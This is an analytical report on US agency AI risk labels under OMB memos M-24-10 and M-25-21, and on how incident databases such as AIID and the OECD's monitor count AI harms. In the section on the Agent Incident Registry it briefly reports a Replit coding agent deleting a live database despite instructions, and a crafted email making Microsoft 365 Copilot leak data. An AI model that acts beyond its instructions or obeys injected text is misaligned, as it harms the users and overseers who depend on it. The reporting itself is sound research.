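The 2024 inventory used two risk labels from OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10. The memo defined "rights-impacting" AI by its effect on a particular person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to services, and "safety-impacting" AI as AI that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, infrastructure or valuable assets. A use could have both labels. In 2025, memo M-25-21 merged them into one, "high-impact".

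Sources disagree on how much the test itself changed. Brookings reports that the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and that the 2025 rules cover only AI that is "the principal basis" for them. An earlier Brookings article describes the change mainly as a merger of the two labels. The memos show that the definition kept its central test, while the rule for presuming that a use is risky became narrower:

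| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the definition | Output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects; for safety, AI that directly produces an action also counts | Output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects |
| When OMB presumes that a use on its list is risky | The AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | The AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision or action |
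| Who can decide that a listed use is not risky | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing |
| When the agency must tell OMB | Within 30 days | On request |

Suppose an agency uses software that suggests possible matches for a suspect's face. The 2024 and 2025 rules both list identifying suspects. Under the 2024 rules, if the matches significantly influenced whom investigators pursued, the agency had to treat the software as rights-impacting unless its chief AI officer showed otherwise. Under the 2025 rules, an official could argue that investigators make the real decision, so the match isn't a principal basis for it and the presumption doesn't apply. The official might then choose "not high-impact" and give no reason.

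OMB also shortened the list in 2025. The 2024 version included detecting emotions, catching students who cheat, making recommendations about child custody and choosing whom to audit financially. None of these now has its own category. The tools the IRS uses to choose audits, for example, could still meet the definition of high-impact, but they are no longer presumed to.

M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so even when a person reviews the output, an agency needs to consider how much weight its staff give it.

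Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", because AI usually informs a person within a larger process. Friedler thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She argues that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the 2025 inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow".

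Both criticisms apply to the 2024 definition too, since it had the same central test. Friedler's alternative would be easier to apply, but it could also cover a chatbot that summarises a case file. The 2024 presumption seems a better compromise, because it applied a broader test only to listed sensitive purposes.

### How many uses have the label

In 2024, agencies labelled 351 entries (16.5%) as rights- or safety-impacting. In 2025, they labelled 445 (12.3%) as high-impact. The number rose by about a quarter, but the share fell. Government Executive reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445. Without that department, the share would be 7%.

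The share of uses labeled high-impact fell mainly because new entries were less likely to have that label. Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses between the two years, and 249 of these (19%) were labeled high-impact in 2025. Their figures imply that only 196 of the 2,279 unmatched entries (9%) had the label.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, but labeled very few of them high-impact. FedScoop called the low number eyebrow-raising, given the department's public health mission. Part of the difference from Veterans Affairs may be legitimate, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals full of diagnostic equipment, while the health department does a lot of research, regulation and administration. But the health department also runs Medicare, and allocating care under public insurance is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the Medicare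 entries would be a good place to start checking.

NASA had one high-impact use when it answered FedScoop's questions. It had initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after an assessment that they did not qualify. NASA also pointed out that most of its AI was still in research. This explains why it had so few deployed high-impact uses better than it explains why it labeled so few uses high-impact, because OMB's list also covers expected uses. At Veterans Affairs, for example, more than half of the high-impact uses were not deployed.

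### Which uses lost the label

Two studies followed individual uses from one year to the next:

| | Brookings | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uses matched between 2024 and 2025 | Over 1,000 | 1,332 |
| Of these, rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 | 207 | 272 |
| High-impact in 2025 | 175 (85%) | 228 (84%) |
| No longer in the top category | 32 (15%) | 44 (16%) |
| Newly high-impact | 8 | 13, plus 8 with a blank or unclear label in 2024 |

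Das and colleagues could follow many renamed uses that Brookings could not, which gave them 65 more risky uses to compare. If their matches include all of Brookings' matches, 12 of the extra 65 (18%) lost the top risk label, so renamed uses were only slightly more likely to lose it. Both studies found that about one use in six lost the label, so the matching method changes the number of downgrades much more than the rate.

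Neither study could follow every use. In Das and colleagues' data, 79 of the 351 risky uses from 2024 have no match in 2025. Depending on what happened to those 79, between 13% and 35% of the 351 could have continued without the label.

Even so, relabelling explains little of the overall decline. If all 44 downgraded uses had kept their label, the high-impact share in 2025 would have been 13.5% instead of 12.3%.

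Only 16 of the 110 entries labelled "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" are known to be downgrades. Das and colleagues could match 61 of the 110 to an entry from 2024, and 16 of those had been rights- or safety-impacting. Another 44 had been neither. For these 44, the new label is more cautious than the old one, because the agency now acknowledges that the use falls into a sensitive category.

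### The reasons agencies give

Of the 44 downgraded uses, 28 went straight to "not high-impact", which requires no explanation, and 18 of those had none. The "presumed" label does require one, and 109 of the 110 entries complied, but they contain only 69 distinct texts. Das and colleagues found four common approaches:

- Some entries just restate the definition. All 32 of the Justice Department's entries with this label use the same sentence, which denies that the output is a principal basis for a significant decision.
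- Some point to the people who use the output. One Homeland Security entry states that officers can use its results only as investigative leads, but not how they weigh a match.
- Some stress that the use is limited. Customs and Border Protection describes facial matching at airline check-in as optional for travellers.
- Some put off the decision. Several Energy Department entries state that the tool is still in development and nobody has determined its impact.

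LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool used at the Justice Department, shows how little a standard sentence explains. The department described the tool's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025 but changed its label from "rights-impacting" to "presumed". It left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

The narrower presumption might justify the change, since a tool can influence an investigation without being a principal basis for any decision. The Department of Justice had also said in its notes on the 2024 inventory that it would keep reassessing its labels. But to judge the change, a reader would need to know how investigators use the results, which the standard sentence doesn't cover.

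An agency can give a specific reason for a risk label and still leave out how officials use the tool's output. Homeland Security uses ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, to produce leads. According to FedScoop, the department argues that ELITE isn't high-impact because it outputs only standardised addresses. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, found the classification "jarring to see". An address can be a minor detail in a file or the reason officers visit a particular house, so the department's explanation should cover what officers do with it.

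Similar tools can also get different labels. In 2024, Veterans Affairs gave two entries for Vivid ultrasound systems the same risk labels. In 2025, it described the same output for both but labeled only one high-impact, and it did not explain the difference in either entry.

### Missing answers and the April 2026 deadline

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 uses, or 45%, and 94 of those belonged to Veterans Affairs. Only 18% of deployed high-impact uses had established training for the staff who operate the AI. The Justice Department described the training as in progress in all of its entries, and Veterans Affairs left the answer blank in all of its own.

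Gaps like these existed before the new label. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* notes that Homeland Security often left questions about impact unanswered in 2024.

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. Several agencies edited their inventories around that date, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes:

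| Agency | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
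| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; its other two high-impact entries gave no information about appeals |
| Labor | Added risk labels, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Kept one high-impact use, with no completed independent review |

Veterans Affairs told FedScoop that it had complied. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. NASA said its high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its entry showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was still checking its uses. The Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security departments had not posted updates.

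These edits quickly made the 85% figure outdated. The percentages in Das and colleagues' paper imply about 227 deployed high-impact uses in OMB's combined file, including 94 at Veterans Affairs with blank answers. If the department's new answers are complete, the share of uses with gaps would fall to roughly 45%. The paperwork would be much improved, but it would still be only the agency's own account of its safeguards.

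Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. The department had been through a long partial government shutdown, although Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a deadline it had known about. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of its risk fields, but some of its other changes removed information:

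- Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travellers from "high-impact" to the "presumed" label, gave no reason and deleted the risk answers it had already provided.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. The agency deleted the risk answers, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they meet conditions such as being limited in scale and duration.
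- The same agency changed a translation tool from pre-deployment to deployed and gave June 2025 as the start date. A high-impact tool for immigration interviews had therefore been running for about a year before the inventory showed it.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that when the department lowers a rating, "the file gets thinner". But the department explained at least one downgrade well in the update. It wrote that a database of visa applicants serves only as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. It also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and described the safeguards.

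### How to check a label

A reader with the public files can test a label in a few steps:

1. Find the use in the 2024 and 2025 files and in any later version on the agency's website. Compare the risk label, life-cycle stage, start date, description of outputs and risk answers. Save a copy, because agencies overwrite old versions.
2. Look for the purpose on both OMB lists. If it appears only on the 2024 list, the change in the rules may explain a downgrade.
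3. If the label changed but the outputs didn't, ask whether the agency changed the system, the way staff use it, or only its reading of the rules. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use doesn't qualify, as far as law and policy allow.
4. If the agency argues that people make the final decision, ask what other evidence they see and how often they reject the AI's output. For a tool that ranks cases, ask what happens to the people it ranks low, since staff may never look at their files.
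5. If a deployed use has become a pilot, ask for its size, its end date and the chief AI officer's certification, which M-25-21 requires for the exemption.
6. Compare the label with those of similar tools, especially within the same agency.

A downgrade is most suspicious when it comes close to a deadline, the tool remains in use with the same outputs, the agency gives no reason or only a standard one, and the risk answers have been deleted. The travellers' identity tool fits much of this pattern. But timing alone is weak evidence. The Energy Department relabelled its two Copilot products around the deadline, but a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a significant decision, so the original label may well have been wrong.

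An auditor should also draw a random sample from the deployed uses without the high-impact label. The 2025 file has about 1,040 deployed uses, and roughly 813 of them lack the label. If 5% of those 813 should have had it, about 41 more uses would need safeguards, an increase of 18% over the 227 that agencies labelled.

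## How news reports become records in incident databases

Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and three weeks later a regulator opens an investigation. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) would file both news stories under one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) could easily create two records, because its software stops adding stories to an event after four days. The same event would then add two incidents to AIM's total but only one to AIID's.

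### What AIID counts as an incident

AIID separates reports from incidents. A report is one source, usually a news story, while an incident is the editors' short account of the event behind one or more reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Before opening a new one, an editor asks five questions:

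- Did a specific event happen?
- Did it involve an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the AI help cause the harm, or would much the same harm probably have happened without it?
- Did someone or something suffer harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

AIID editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are disputed, and they may remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. A count of AIID incidents is therefore a count of public allegations, some much better supported than others.

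The question about causes rules out a lot of news about AI companies. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary weak access controls, the leak is outside AIID's scope. The question about harm rules out most chatbot outages, even ones that draw thousands of complaints. By the same test, a made-up legal citation counts if it appears in a court filing but not if it stays in a private draft.

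An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. An event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed.

Many reports describe a risk but no event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain that such reports had been piling up in AIID's review queue. One described how slight changes to street signs could fool machine learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. The editors created a separate category, "issues", for these reports.

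AIID's editors also introduced "variants" because the number of incidents had more than doubled that year and they expected generative AI to make it grow much faster. A variant is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. If one hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants at 50 companies, AIID could record this as one incident with 49 variants or as 50 incidents. The current guide lets editors choose full incidents when variants would hide important differences, such as who was involved or how institutions responded. Readers who count only incidents therefore can't assume that editors treated every repeated failure the same way.

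### One event or several

When a new report arrives, AIID's editors search for an existing incident by name, place, system and distinctive phrases. If they find one that covers the same event, they attach the report to it. They normally add reports of lawsuits, recalls and apologies to the original incident too, however late they come.

Editors match reports to incidents by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that could help them. It turns the text of a report and of each incident into lists of numbers, then ranks the incidents by how similar their numbers are to the report's. The researchers used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, holding back some of the reports for testing. The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time, or 77% when it had only titles.

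But every report in the test already belonged to an incident, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software could recognise a report that needs a new incident record, which is the harder part of the editor's job. An editor who relied too much on the suggestions might attach a report of a new event to an old incident, making the incident count too low.

Some incidents in AIID overlap deliberately. The database can have one incident for a disinformation campaign and another for a single fake video within it, if the video has its own date, victim or consequences. The same news story may support both. The separate entry helps readers find the video, but anyone adding up incidents counts part of the campaign twice.

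*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes the cases that gave editors the most trouble. Some have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. AIID records the scandal as a single incident, though one could argue for an incident per family.

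When similar car crashes recur, news reports often lack the technical details editors need to tell them apart, and investigators may also group the crashes. AIID counts a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents as one incident. It also counts Autopilot mistaking the Moon for a yellow traffic light as one incident.

Harm can also be so diffuse that it is hard to identify a particular victim. For example, AIID lists an incident in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result.

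The public record often leaves out basic facts about the system, and sometimes nobody has them because the logs no longer exist. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues consider this uncertainty unavoidable and want databases to record it, for example by marking which causes are known and which are only possible.

AIID's editors date an incident by when the event happened or, failing that, by when the first harm occurred. They use the date of a lawsuit or news story only if they can't establish either. Because some events come to light years later, incident counts for the most recent period will tend to be too low until editors add those events.

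### How AIM turns news into records

AIM works on a much larger scale, and language models make most of the decisions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps, which run every day:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
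2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, using their content instead of the summary. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label. An "incident" becomes a "hazard", for instance, if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. If no article describes either, the event counts as unrelated.
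4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries. It writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm, severity and people affected.
5. The software finds the ten existing records whose summaries are most similar to the new one. Then o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM gets a new record.

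The vote among articles is a sensible check, because a short summary can easily mislead a model. But many outlets rewrite the same news agency story and can repeat its mistakes, so the check is weaker than the number of articles suggests. If GPT-4o mini wrongly discards an event at the first filter, no later step appears to restore it, so the process is better at removing false inclusions than at recovering omissions. California's review of its agencies' answers had the same weakness. The OECD's methodology gives no error rates for any step.

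The software collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD says articles published after that are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The comparison with similar records should catch some of these duplicates, but a summary of a court ruling may look very different from a summary of the accident that led to it.

This kind of duplication is probably uneven. A minor accident may get one day of coverage and one record, while a death that leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a verdict could get four records. AIM would then overstate the share of incidents serious enough to have a long aftermath. Details may also go out of date, because the model writes them when the record enters AIM. If someone injured in a crash dies two weeks later, the original record may still describe an injury.

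The model could also make the opposite mistake and merge separate incidents because their summaries are so alike. For example, pupils at two schools might circulate fake nude images of classmates in the same week.

The OECD's methodology gives two different figures for AIM's daily output. In one place, about 1,000 events a day produce around 10 incidents or hazards. In another, the average is 30 a day. Over a year, those rates would produce about 3,650 and 10,950 records. The figures might date from different periods, or one might count events before the software groups them, but the OECD doesn't explain the difference. Counting the records in a dated download is a safer way to get a rate.

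The OECD introduced these steps in November 2024 in place of older machine learning techniques, and it is reclassifying the earlier records with the new method. Until it finishes, a trend that spans November 2024 may partly reflect the change of method. Repeating an old search may also give different results for the same months.

Even the word "incident" differs between the two databases. The OECD reserves it for events that led to actual harm, directly or indirectly, and calls an event that could plausibly have done so a hazard. AIID includes near harms among its incidents. The likely treatment of four events shows the difference:

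| Event | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a cyclist | Incident | Incident |
| A driverless car runs a red light and nobody is hurt | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard |
| Researchers show that they can fool a car's camera | Issue | Hazard, or no record |
| A regulator opens an investigation a month after the crash | Another report on the same incident | Possibly a new record |

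### What the rules do to the totals

A study of harm to workers found 600 incidents in AIM and 57 in AIID. It is tempting to conclude that AIM covers the subject ten times as well, but the two searches were very different. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, ran both in August 2024:

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Place | United States | Anywhere |
| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | The whole database |
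| How Ledford found the incidents | Automatic label listing "workers" among those affected | Seven keyword searches, then manual sorting |
| Harm that might happen later | Included | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

The keyword searches found 126 AIID incidents. Ledford kept those in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace, and excluded incidents such as firings and leadership changes inside AI companies. Nobody filtered the AIM results this way, and AIM's "workers" label could cover both engineers under pressure to build AI and people whose jobs AI had changed.

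About 35% of AIM's 600 incidents were marked as future threats. Removing them leaves roughly 390, still almost seven times AIID's figure. Part of that gap must come from AIM's size, since AIID had only 721 incidents on all subjects at the time. Without reading the 390 incidents, it is impossible to tell how much of the rest comes from better coverage, a looser label or duplicate records.

The AIID figure also depends on the method. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Different keywords would probably have produced a different total. Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough on this subject to support comprehensive policy for protecting workers.

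Some researchers pool several databases, which is another source of duplicates. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. They combined 9,705 entries: 7,027 from AIM, 1,200 from AIID and 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. They used one article per entry, so a heavily reported event got no extra weight within a database. But they acknowledge that they didn't remove duplicates of events that appeared in more than one database.

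If every AIID and AIAAIC entry were also in AIM, the pool of 9,705 entries would cover at most 7,027 different events, and 28% of the entries would be repeats. The real share is probably lower, but famous cases are the most likely to appear in all three databases and be counted three times. These duplicates make the pooled total unreliable as a count of AI incidents worldwide. Popchanovska and colleagues report their main results for each database separately, which keeps duplicates between databases from distorting the percentages. For example, response types missing from an earlier list of safety measures, such as legal action and public denials, made up 37% of the labels in AIID and 42% in AIM.

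### Would another person choose the same label?

Most statistics from these databases depend on labels for the type of harm, its cause or its severity. One way to test a label is to have two people apply it separately and compare their answers. Jiao, Chen and colleagues did this in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. Two team members labelled the incidents independently, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random sample of 150.

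For most labels they used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Suppose two people choosing labels at random would disagree on 75 incidents out of 100, and the real labellers disagree on 25. Alpha is then 1 − 25/75, or 0.67, even though the labellers agreed on 75% of the incidents. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and accept 0.67 to 0.80 only for tentative ones.

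Jiao and colleagues scored 0.73 for agreement on the category of harm and 0.67 on the "failure mode", the main thing that went wrong. They therefore call their findings about failure modes provisional. Agreement on flags marking a plausible worst case was 0.58 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa.

The labellers could give each incident only one main failure mode, and people might disagree about which one fits. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team recorded the failure mode as an unreliable system. Another reader could reasonably have blamed the school for letting an alarm bring armed police before anyone had checked it.

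Two labels were particularly hard to tell apart: using AI in a way that breaks the norms of its setting, and failing to follow rules or regulations. They cover 398 and 227 incidents, nearly half the total, so the finding that broken norms were the most common failure is uncertain. But both labels belong to the same broad group, failures in how people and organisations deploy AI. Confusing them doesn't change the group's total of 779, so the finding that these failures outnumber the 196 technical ones is much more reliable. An analyst who doubts detailed labels can often get a more reliable result by combining the ones that people confuse.

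The two labellers settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave every incident a final label, but another pair might have chosen different labels. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced such differences among people labelling AIID incidents but never removed them.

Language models can label far more incidents than people can. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify AIID's incidents and rate their severity across ten categories of harm. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but doesn't give a figure for the level of agreement.

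This is encouraging, but if experts often disagree about a label, matching their level of agreement isn't much of an achievement. A consensus also evens out individual quirks, so an expert would normally agree with it more closely than with another expert. A model whose agreement with the consensus only matches the agreement between two experts may therefore be somewhat worse than a typical expert. MIT itself recommends treating patterns in the data as indicative and checking them by other means.

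A test of security labels had much worse results. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks the ten most important ones for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 records into 20 risk categories or mark them as out of scope. As a check, they applied the same categories to 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26% of the existing label assignments.

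The result looks more like a warning than the small-scale corroboration Lambros and Wilson describe. If each of the 46 incidents had one label, 26% would be 12 matches, and the margin of error would put the match rate between about 16% and 40%, all below half. The test covered only incidents with agents, so it doesn't give an error rate for the main collection.

People checked samples of the models' labels in that collection by hand. The label "prompt injection" (tricking a model with hidden or hostile instructions) was correct 93% of the time, but the label for weaknesses in the stores of numerical data that AI applications search was correct only 13% of the time. Lambros and Wilson adjust their counts for these errors, which a reader working from the raw labels couldn't do.

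Some of the confusion comes from overlapping categories. OWASP had separate categories for misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI and getting around content filters, and a deepfake video that spreads political lies fits the first two and possibly the third. The records also stretch the meaning of "incident", because 6,297 of the 6,639 came from databases of software vulnerabilities. AIID would treat most vulnerabilities as issues unless someone had exploited them.

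### Who gets counted in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower subject, AI agents that act through tools or with authority people have given them. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Nearly a fifth of the candidates were repeats, which suggests that pooling overlapping sources without checking for duplicates can lead to substantial double counting.

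One record can represent an event, a whole attack campaign or a software vulnerability, however many people it affected. The registry excludes deepfakes, audits of biased outputs and non-generative systems that decide eligibility, so it leaves out many of the harms in AIID and AIM.

Kumar and colleagues also separate real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. That counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That counts as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The proportion of real harm depends almost entirely on how a case became public:

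| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the real world | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability reported by its discoverer | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Overall, 38% of records involved real harm, but that share would fall sharply if security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities next year, even if no agent became safer. The 38% also includes cases in which someone attacked the AI or a person acted on its output. Among generative systems where the agent itself acted, 81 of 336 records (24%) involved real harm.

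That 24% depends heavily on a few prolific sources. One security blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without those records the share rises to 31%, and without the records from the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

The registry's labels have had limited testing. One curator made or approved the first set, and a second person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the curator's labels, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful one, so Kumar and colleagues don't report an agreement score. They mark 113 records where it is debatable who or what acted. Of the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm, but that figure could be between 27% and 42% depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

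## Turning incident counts into statements about risk

Even with perfect labels and no duplicates, the number of incidents in a database would not measure how dangerous AI is. It depends on how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how often the harm gets into the database:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance of recording**

Any duplicates and false inclusions come on top of this. Suppose that in one year the use of a chatbot doubles, harm per use falls by a third, and the chance of recording rises by half:

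| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Doubles |
| Harms per 10,000 uses | 3 | 2 | Falls by a third |
| Total harms | 300 | 400 | Rises by a third |
| Chance of recording | 20% | 30% | Rises by half |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 120 | Doubles |

The incident count doubles even though each use is safer, and total harm rises by only a third. The count alone gives neither the harm per use, which a regulator needs to judge whether the chatbot has improved, nor the total harm, which a health service needs to plan for the people affected.

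### Why the chance of recording changes

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of all harms got through each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the database. If 60% got through each stage, nearly 5% would reach it. The count would triple even though the number of harms had not changed.

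Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot answer in English can go viral in a day, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news. In their study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues expect to have undercounted slow harms such as emotional dependency, because these rarely produce a single event to report. For AI agents, Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report safeguards that worked, and they warn against using any count in their registry to estimate how often agents fail.

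The count also depends on how much the people who run a database search for incidents. AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Some were recent, and others came from searches for events that the database had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). These searches improve coverage, but they also make the total grow faster. They can change old figures too, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

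### The OECD's rising count

The OECD counted 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. These figures don't show whether harm per use changed, because that also depends on how much use grew. Assuming the chance of recording an incident stayed the same, harm per use would be unchanged if use grew 3.5 times, halved if it grew sevenfold, and 75% higher if it doubled. The OECD also switched to a new method of finding incidents in late 2024, which may explain part of the increase.

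The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) draws conclusions about media coverage, not about risk per use. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes have a growing share of coverage, some have a shrinking share, and others have a share that rises and falls. A theme's share can shrink even as its incidents increase. If a theme went from 20% of 92 monthly incidents to 10% of 324, its count would rise from about 18 to about 32.

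The OECD has also compared incidents with all news about AI. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described the rate as stable. By November, the OECD reported on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. This comparison helps correct for growing media interest in AI, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' finances, the incident share would fall without AI becoming any safer.

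When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 records (37%) were hazards, which means they didn't describe harm. In November 2026 the hazards included a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. A record's date can also differ from the date of the event. An AI agent breached an Australian government website in June, but one record of the breach is dated November because it came from news of the government's response. Anyone using the formula should remove the hazards and check the dates first.

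*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests accounting for unreported incidents by giving a range. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, and all we know is that it catches between 10% and 50% of all incidents each year. The true number is then between 200 and 1,000 in the first year and between 400 and 2,000 in the second, so incidents could have fallen by as much as 60% or grown as much as tenfold.

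*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to narrow that range. Its model takes AIID incidents, adds estimates of exposure, corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to account for bursts of public attention. The correction for delay seems sensible, but using search trends is riskier. A serious incident makes people search for it, so the model could attribute part of a real increase in incidents to publicity.

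### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues start by fixing exactly what they want to count. Their questions have four parts, which they call SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period, such as a calendar year.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

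| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Number of users multiplied by a rate from a survey |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | |

The rule is to abstain if the experts can't agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. Confidence in the final result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

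If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. Combining that trend with the trend in exposure gives four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
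| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

As with growth rates in government inventories, a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, but a changing one doesn't.

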